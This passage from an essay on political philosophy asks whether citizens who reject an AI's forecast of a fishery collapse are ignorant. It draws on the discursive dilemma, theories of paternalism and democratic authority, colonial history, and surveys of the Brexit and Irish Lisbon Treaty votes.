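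People's prior opinions affect whether they find an AI credible. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, as did younger people and those who had used it before. An islander may therefore distrust the AI partly because he disagrees with it. If so, the ministry can't assume that he rejected the forecast because he dislikes machines.

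None of these studies tested a forecast that gave only a probability. The AI in the debunking experiments gave people facts about things that had already happened, and it was much less persuasive without them. An AI that announces only a 60% chance of collapse would probably be similarly unpersuasive. If few people believed it, we could infer little about their ability to understand evidence.

The ministry could test directly for prejudice against machines. If a panel of biologists also independently arrived at 60%, the ministry could send some households the AI's forecast and others the panel's. Similar rates of rejection would suggest that people objected to the number rather than the machine.

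### A price worth paying

In June 2016 the British voted to leave the European Union, although most economists who had made forecasts expected this to damage the economy. YouGov polled more than 4,900 people about Brexit between 12 and 19 July 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *Old Leave voters think Brexit is worth it*. *The 'extremists' on both sides of the Brexit debate* (Smith, 2017) reports that 61% of Leave voters called significant damage to the British economy a price worth paying for Brexit, 20% said it was not, and 19% didn't know.

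Many of the 61% would probably have voted the same way even with better forecasts. The 20% are more puzzling, because they voted for something that economists said would do damage they were unwilling to accept. Some may have changed their minds in the year after the vote. Others, like the disbelieving islanders, presumably didn't expect the damage.

But people can easily say they accept damage they don't expect to suffer. Only 39% of Leave voters said they would accept losing their own job, or a family member losing one, for Brexit, and 38% said they would not. Half of those aged 65 and over accepted this, compared with a quarter of those aged 18 to 24, but many of the older voters no longer had a job to lose. The poll would be clearer evidence that voters thought Brexit outweighed the damage if YouGov had also asked how likely they thought the damage was.

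Some Remain voters, like those who rejected the economists' advice, put other things before the economy. In all, 34% of them said that significant economic damage would be worth it to stay in the EU. If economists had forecast that staying would do the damage, many of these voters would have rejected expert advice too, and for similar reasons.

People also compare a warning with what they expect from the alternative. IPPR's *Concern about the economic consequences of Brexit* describes a YouGov poll taken ten days before the referendum. Voters tended to think leaving would be bad for the economy, but only 19% thought remaining would be good for it, and 24% thought remaining would damage it. A voter could believe the forecast about leaving and still see little to gain by staying.

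### The habit of blaming ignorance

In a 1996 paper, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term "naive realism" for people's feeling that they see things as they are. This feeling leads people to expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. If he doesn't, they often conclude that he lacks the information, reasons badly or is biased. Experts may do this as readily as anyone else. Economists who expected the public to agree once it heard the expert view would have been wrong on all three questions that Sapienza and Zingales tested.

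The most important number in judging a rejection is how often *informed* people reject the forecast. People can misjudge this number because they tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do. In a 1977 experiment, Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around a campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed 33%. An official who accepts the AI's forecast is likewise likely to overestimate how many informed islanders would accept it. He would then see each rejection as stronger evidence of ignorance than it is.

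Experts also overestimate how clearly they have explained themselves. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for a listener to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. A forecaster who knows exactly what a storm surge or a fish stock collapse involves can make the same mistake. Officials who want to show that voters were ignorant should therefore first question whether their own letter was clear, and test it on people who know nothing about fisheries.

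Islanders can make the same mistake about the AI's supporters. They may assume that anyone who believes the 60% has never been to sea or is paid by a fish farm. Naive realism is therefore a reason to distrust either side's account of why the other disagrees, but not a reason to think that the islanders are right about the fishery.

### Counting the ignorant

People's reasons for rejecting warnings vary so much that a government can't use a study of one warning to estimate how many people reject another out of ignorance. The studies of overconfidence and conspiracy theories also covered subjects on which the evidence is very one-sided. People who reject a well-established scientific finding are more likely to be misinformed than people who reject a forecast that gives an event a 60% chance when reasonable experts might put it at 40%.

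Suppose the ministry interviews 200 islanders who voted against the forecast and finds that 30 never heard it, 40 thought a collapse meant a bad season, and 60 understood it but thought it too high. Another 40 accepted it but put the fishing life first, and 30 accepted it but didn't expect the compensation. If only those who hadn't heard or understood the forecast are ignorant, 70 of the 200 are, or 35%. If disbelief is also ignorance, the total is 130, or 65%. A tribunal that asks whether a rejecter is more likely than not to be ignorant will therefore answer no under the first definition and yes under the second, using the same interviews.

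The interviews could narrow this gap. If 15 of the 60 disbelievers hold beliefs that their own logbooks contradict, or dismiss the forecast for a reason that would be bad whatever the state of the fishery, the tribunal can add them to the 70 without relying on the AI, for a total of 85, or a little over 42%.

A legally binding promise of compensation might persuade the 30 islanders who didn't expect to be paid, but clearer letters and evidence about the AI's record would not.

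## What changes when the one who rejects is a people

A person who ignores a warning has his own reasons, even if he struggles to explain them. But a people decides by counting votes, and a majority can vote the same way for different reasons. The ministry can learn from interviews why each islander voted as he did, but it may not find a reason that belongs to the island as a whole.

### Three blocs

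Suppose 900 islanders vote, split into three equal blocs. The *closers* accept the AI's 60% forecast and so want to close the fishery. The *traditionalists* accept the forecast too, but they care so much about the fishing life that they would keep fishing anyway. The *doubters* put the chance of collapse at about 27%, but they would vote to close if they thought the AI was right.

| Bloc | Is the forecast right? | If it is right, should the fishery close? | Vote |
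| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closers (300) | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Traditionalists (300) | Yes | No | Stay open |
| Doubters (300) | No | Yes | Stay open |
| Majority | Yes, 600 to 300 | Yes, 600 to 300 | Stay open, 600 to 300 |

Two-thirds of the islanders accept the forecast, two-thirds think the fishery should close if the forecast is right, and two-thirds vote to keep it open. Each islander's views are consistent, but the three majority views taken together are not.

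Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) gives the example of three judges who must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks both conditions are met. Another thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, and the third thinks the defendant's conduct would have been a breach but the contract was invalid. So a majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

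Majority voting isn't the only method with this problem. List and Pettit had proved two years earlier that no method can always combine people's judgements on linked questions into a complete and consistent set if it accepts any consistent views people hold, counts everyone equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question.

A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of these demands, but which one it gives up may decide the result. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, compares two procedures. If the islanders vote only on whether to close the fishery, and keep their reasons private, it stays open. If they vote on the forecast and on what to do if it is right, and then accept whatever follows, they close it, although 600 of them want it open. A ministry that wanted a closure could get one by choosing the second procedure.

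Voting on reasons can also block a decision that everyone supports. In one of List's examples, every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat, a third for scientific reasons, a third for religious reasons and a third for economic ones. A majority rejects each reason, so a legislature that required agreement on a reason would not protect the habitat.

List shows that these conflicts become almost certain in a large group if each person independently has between a 50% and about a 71% chance of accepting each of two premises. At 60%, for instance, a clear majority accepts each premise, but only 36% of people accept both. Real voters' answers to the two premises are probably linked, because people who trust the AI may also be more willing to close, and this link makes a conflict less likely.

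An adviser who reports that the people disbelieved the AI is therefore wrong about this island, where 600 of the 900 believed it. The closers voted as she advised. The traditionalists agree with her about the fish but disagree about what the fishing life is worth. She could call only the doubters ignorant, and only if disbelief counts as ignorance or if they doubted the AI for demonstrably bad reasons.

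The doubters did not win the vote alone, however. If the adviser strikes out all their ballots, the result is a tie. If she counts them as votes to close, because the doubters would have voted that way had they believed the AI, closure wins by 600 to 300. If information would have changed the votes of only *x* doubters, closure wins when 300 + *x* is greater than 600 − *x*, so *x* must be more than 150.

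In the ministry's interviews, a quarter of the disbelievers had demonstrably bad reasons. A quarter of the disbelievers is 75 people. If all 75 had voted to close, the fishery would still have stayed open, by 525 votes to 375. To set a vote aside for ignorance, a government has to show that ignorance changed the result, not just that some voters were ignorant.

### Protecting the closers from the majority

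The man on the bridge falls into the river alone. If the fish stock collapses, the 300 who voted for closure lose their living along with everyone else, even though they believed the warning. Children who had no vote lose it too.

*Paternalism by and towards Groups* (Grill 2018) argues that we should judge whether a policy is paternalistic separately for each person it interferes with, not for the policy as a whole. Closing the fishery is not paternalistic towards the closers, because they want it. Closing it for the traditionalists' own good is hard paternalism, since they know the risk and accept it. Closing it for the doubters' own good is soft paternalism if their disbelief is ignorance, and hard paternalism if it isn't. Closing it to protect the closers from the other two blocs isn't paternalism, because the government would be stopping some people from harming others. Mill's principle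 allows that, and the government need not call anyone ignorant.

Grill (2022), in *Paternalistic Voting*, raises the possibility that voters are paternalists too when they vote for a policy that will interfere with other people against their will, for their own good. A voter who would accept the risk himself but votes to close for the doubters' sake is doing this.

Grill also considers a case in which one person wants to punch a second, the second wants to punch a third, and the third wants to punch the first. Separating them protects each from being punched by another. None of them benefits from being stopped from throwing his own punch, so Grill thinks separating them is not paternalistic even if all three object.

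Fishing is often like this. If a hundred boats take equal catches, an owner who ties up his boat removes a hundredth of the pressure on the stock, and his future depends almost entirely on what the other 99 do. A closure helps him by stopping the others. On Grill's reasoning, then, a closure might hardly be paternalistic towards anyone, even if all 900 islanders had voted against it.

People who want the risk itself are an exception. Grill contrasts the three punchers with football supporters who brawl because they take pride in risking injury for their team, and also mentions people so committed to self-reliance that they want nobody to protect them. Some traditionalists may likewise want the island's survival to depend on its own decisions, and protecting them from their neighbours' boats would still be paternalism.

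The blocs can't each have the policy they prefer. If the traditionalists and doubters keep fishing, the closers can't protect their share of the stock, so somebody has to decide for all the blocs. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* describes the same difficulty in public health, where a measure usually covers a whole group and nobody can opt out, even though some members don't consent.

### Who made you boss?

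A democrat can say that the island makes decisions for everyone by vote, and has just done so. Nearly every public decision harms some of the people who voted against it. If that harm were enough to overturn a vote, a government could overturn any vote it thought mistaken. The closers had the same say as everyone else, and they can campaign for another ballot.

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund agrees that a vote can bind people who are right to oppose it, but he denies that fairness is enough to explain why. Tossing a coin is also fair, since it gives everyone equal influence, but few people would feel bound by a law chosen that way. He thinks a vote has authority partly because public debate and voting do better than chance at finding good decisions. His model is the jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner just because he disagrees with the verdict.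 The trial was a serious attempt to find the truth, so within limits its verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong.

This approach emphasizes how the islanders reached their decision. If the ministry published the forecast, scientists and fishermen argued about it in public, and voters had time to listen, the vote has a good claim to bind those who favored closure, even if the AI is right. That claim is much weaker if the forecast stayed unpublished until polling day, even if the fish survive.

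Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone should rule because she knows best. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from his consent. If knowledge gave people the right to rule, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule over everyone who mistakenly doubted it. Estlund thinks that people can be entitled to a justification they could accept even when they are wrong, so their doubts block the step from expertise to authority unless they are crazy or vicious.

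Doubts about experts may be reasonable even if the experts deserve trust. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund discusses the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that economists know best about economic policy. Researchers now know to check whether educated people's opinions reflect their race, class, sex or religion, but a reasonable citizen could worry that education comes with other biases nobody has yet learned to look for. An islander could have the same worry about an AI whose overall record is excellent.

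So an adviser might prove that all 300 doubters were ignorant and still have no right to overrule them. Soft paternalists treat a single person's ignorance as enough to permit interference. When a people decides, anyone who wants to interfere because the people are ignorant must also show that he is entitled to. An elected government may be able to show this if the island's constitution lets it overrule a referendum. The company that owns the AI cannot show it by pointing to the AI's forecasts.

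### The right to be wrong

In *Philosophy and Democracy*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1981) makes the bolder claim that the people have "a right to act wrongly", just as they may act stupidly if they choose. His reason, which he takes from Rousseau and does not defend at length, is that people have to obey the law, so they can be free only if they also make it. Their claim to make the law rests on who they are, and would still hold if somebody else turned out to know better.

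Walzer is answering a puzzle from the philosopher Richard Wollheim. A democrat thinks policy A is right, the people choose policy B, and she now seems to believe that the government should carry out both. Walzer imagines she has two buttons on her desk, one for each policy. Her belief that A is right gives her a reason to argue for A and hope it wins, but not to press A's button after the people have chosen B. An official who controlled the harbour gates would be in the same position, however much she trusted the AI.

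Walzer puts limits on this right. A people may not single out some of its members for special treatment or take away anyone's right to take part in later decisions. If the closers all lived around one bay, and the majority voted to fish out that bay and protect the rest, this would look much like singling them out. Walzer also holds that a people may decide only about what belongs to it, so it can redistribute its own income but not a neighbouring nation's. If the fish spend half the year in another country's waters, the islanders have no right to risk that country's catch.

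Walzer wants philosophers who think they have discovered what justice requires to offer their conclusions as gifts, which the people may argue about, adopt in part or ignore. A forecaster could offer her forecast in the same way. But rejecting a good forecast may be harder to undo than rejecting a good theory of justice, because the fish may not recover. Walzer's rule about later decisions protects votes and debates, so a collapse of the fish stock wouldn't break it, although future islanders would have fewer options to vote on.

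He also describes a way to review a vote without handing power to experts. In ancient Athens, a citizen could challenge an assembly decision before a jury of other citizens, chosen by lot, whose verdict took precedence. Nobody claimed that the jurors were wiser than the assembly. The island could similarly let a jury of ordinary islanders hear the evidence on the forecast and order a second vote.

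### Choosing whom to trust

If a people settled only questions of value and left questions of fact to whoever answers them best, two of the island's blocs would have almost nothing to decide. The closers and the doubters both want to close the fishery if the chance of collapse is above 30%, so anyone who can tell them which estimate of that chance to use has in effect cast their votes. If they govern themselves at all on this question, they do so largely by choosing whom to believe.

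Voters choose whom to trust all the time when they follow a party, a union or a well-informed friend. *Authority and Expertise* suggests why no single expert can replace that choice. It argues that following an expert helps people only if they can identify one more easily than they can judge the question themselves. In a country with many points of view, citizens will either have no reason to follow experts or have reason to follow different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody. The closers may have good grounds to trust the AI, while the doubters have some grounds to trust the most experienced fishermen.

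But the doubters' choice of whom to trust also affects the closers. A patient who picks a bad doctor mainly risks his own health, while a bloc that picks a bad forecaster risks everyone's fish. The doubters can reasonably appeal to self-rule against an adviser who wants to choose for them, but that appeal is much weaker against a neighbour who trusted the AI and will lose his boat.

### The epistocrat's answer

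Epistocrats, who think political power should depend on knowledge, take the neighbour's side. Each voter holds a small share of power over other people, and Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks what entitles an ignorant voter to it. He compares voters with jurors. Nobody should enforce the verdict of a jury that pays no attention to the trial, relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, or convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have important decisions forced on them by people who are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or who decided in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

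This principle requires a jury to reach its verdict carefully rather than by guessing, whether or not the verdict is correct. It does not assume that the expert is right, so an adviser who applied it to the islanders would have to examine how they reached their decision and could not count their disagreement with the AI against them.

Brennan also denies committing the expert/boss fallacy. He claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. His principle could take a vote away from an islander who had ignored all the evidence, but it would not give that vote to the AI.

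Brennan and Estlund disagree most sharply about a single bad decision by people who usually decide well. Estlund thinks a good procedure can lend authority even to its mistakes. Brennan thinks a defendant convicted by a careless jury can fairly reply that the jury's record in other cases has no bearing on his. The closers could say the same about an electorate that usually decides well but was careless about the fishery.

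The practical difficulty is deciding who is competent. Brennan discusses a voter exam and accepts several objections to it. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows her clever and reasonable sister may be voting competently, yet she would fail the exam. Reasonable people will disagree about the questions and the pass mark. Those who pass may also share hidden biases. On the island, for example, people with office jobs might do better in the exam than deckhands, and they have less to lose from a closure. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote may therefore be unjust, but he thinks letting incompetent people vote is worse.

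An exam would help the closers less than they might hope. If it covered only what the forecast said and what a collapse would involve, more than 300 of the 600 people who voted to stay open would have to fail before the result changed, even if every closer passed. Explaining the forecast well enough to persuade 151 of the 600 to switch their votes would also change the result. An exam that failed every doubter for disagreeing with the AI would produce only a tie, and it would violate Brennan's principle by judging people's answers instead of their reasoning.

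### Calling a whole people ignorant

An exam tests people one at a time, but rulers have often declared entire peoples unfit to judge for themselves. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a state can act on a justified low opinion of its citizens' reasoning without denying that they are its equals in moral status, and that general laws may be less insulting than a friend's interference because they single nobody out. But he warns officials not to let the judgement that they can do better for people hide a belief that they are better than them, a belief that colonial governments rarely concealed.

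In *On Liberty*, the book that contains the bridge example, Mill withheld his principle of liberty from peoples in what he called "backward states of society" and compared them to children. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

Mill's stated test was whether a people could improve through free and equal discussion, but *On Liberty* gives a colonised people no way to show that it has passed. The officer at the bridge can find out in a minute whether the man knows about the danger, and then has to let him go. A colonial government could judge its subjects without asking them anything, and it would lose its power if it found them ready. The same reasoning was still in use in 1919, when the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former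 German and Ottoman territories under foreign administration because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves".

On 14 December 1960, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, a declaration on independence for colonial countries and peoples. The resolution says that "inadequacy of political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Eighty-nine states voted in favour and none against. Nine abstained, among them Britain, France, Portugal and the United States.

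That is stronger protection than a rebuttable presumption of competence, because a ruler can't overcome it with evidence. Even if a people really is unprepared, the resolution forbids others to keep ruling it for that reason. The resolution concerns independence, so it doesn't settle what an island's own government may do about its own fishery. It is more relevant to a foreign state that offers to run the fishery until the islanders have learned to trust the AI.

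### The Irish No

Democratic governments also attribute votes to ignorance, sometimes with survey evidence. On 12 June 2008, 53.4% of Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, which would change how the European Union makes decisions. The Irish government and the European Commission had both wanted a Yes vote, and each commissioned a survey to find out why voters had said No.

The Commission's survey, Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008), covered 2,000 people in the three days after the vote. No voters' most common reason was that they did not know enough about the treaty and did not want to vote for something unfamiliar. This made up 22% of all the reasons they gave, ahead of protecting Irish identity at 12%. The polling company Millward Brown IMS interviewed 2,101 people for the government in late July, and 42% of No voters cited a lack of knowledge, information or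 understanding. The Irish Times' *Failure to inform voters doomed Lisbon* listed the next reasons as domination by large countries, at 13%, and a bad deal for Ireland, at 8%.

The headline may have been right. The 42% were about 22% of all voters, and the treaty would have passed if a little over 15% of that group had switched to Yes. But neither figure shows how these people would have voted if they had understood the treaty.

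The best evidence on that question comes from the Oireachtas' *Discussion with Professor Richard Sinnott* (2008), a hearing at the Irish parliament where Sinnott, a political scientist, presented more results from the government's survey. About 40% of those who said they understood the treaty well voted No, compared with 77% of those who said they didn't know what it was about at all. If a voter was equally likely to belong to either group, learning that he voted No would raise the chance that he knew nothing about the treaty from 50% to 66%. That is some evidence of ignorance, but not enough to assume it of any particular No voter. People who already liked the European Union may also have been more willing to read about the treaty.

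Sinnott had firmer evidence of misunderstanding. A third of those surveyed thought the treaty provided for conscription into a European army, which anyone could disprove by reading it. Of these, 68% voted No, compared with 39% of those who didn't think so. By contrast, 65% believed that Ireland would lose its European commissioner for five years in every fifteen, as the treaty then provided. This belief made almost no difference to how people voted. Sinnott's explanation is that many of them disliked the loss but accepted it as part of a deal.

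The reason Eurobarometer recorded most often, not understanding the treaty, is also a reasonable one. A voter who votes against a treaty because he knows he doesn't understand it is dealing sensibly with his ignorance, like a patient who won't sign a form he hasn't been able to read. This defence is weaker for an islander who doesn't understand the forecast, because voting to stay open doesn't keep him safe while he finds out.

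Millward Brown IMS found that 22% of Yes voters said they were following advice, most often the government's. Some of them may have known as little about the treaty as the No voters who admitted their ignorance, and chosen someone to trust instead.

A second vote can help show how much information matters if the choice stays the same. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty in 2001 and approved it in 2002. According to Sinnott, the share of No voters who cited a lack of information fell from 39% to 14%. In Ireland's second vote on the Lisbon Treaty, in October 2009, 67% voted Yes. But by then European leaders had agreed that Ireland could keep its commissioner and had given it guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and a financial crisis had made many voters more anxious to stay close to the European Union. Some of those who changed their votes had learned more, but others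 were responding to the new terms or the crisis.

Sinnott told the parliamentary committee that it would be better for people to vote No because they understood the treaty than because they didn't. The same applies to voting Yes, but no government proposed a third vote to check how many Yes voters had understood the treaty.
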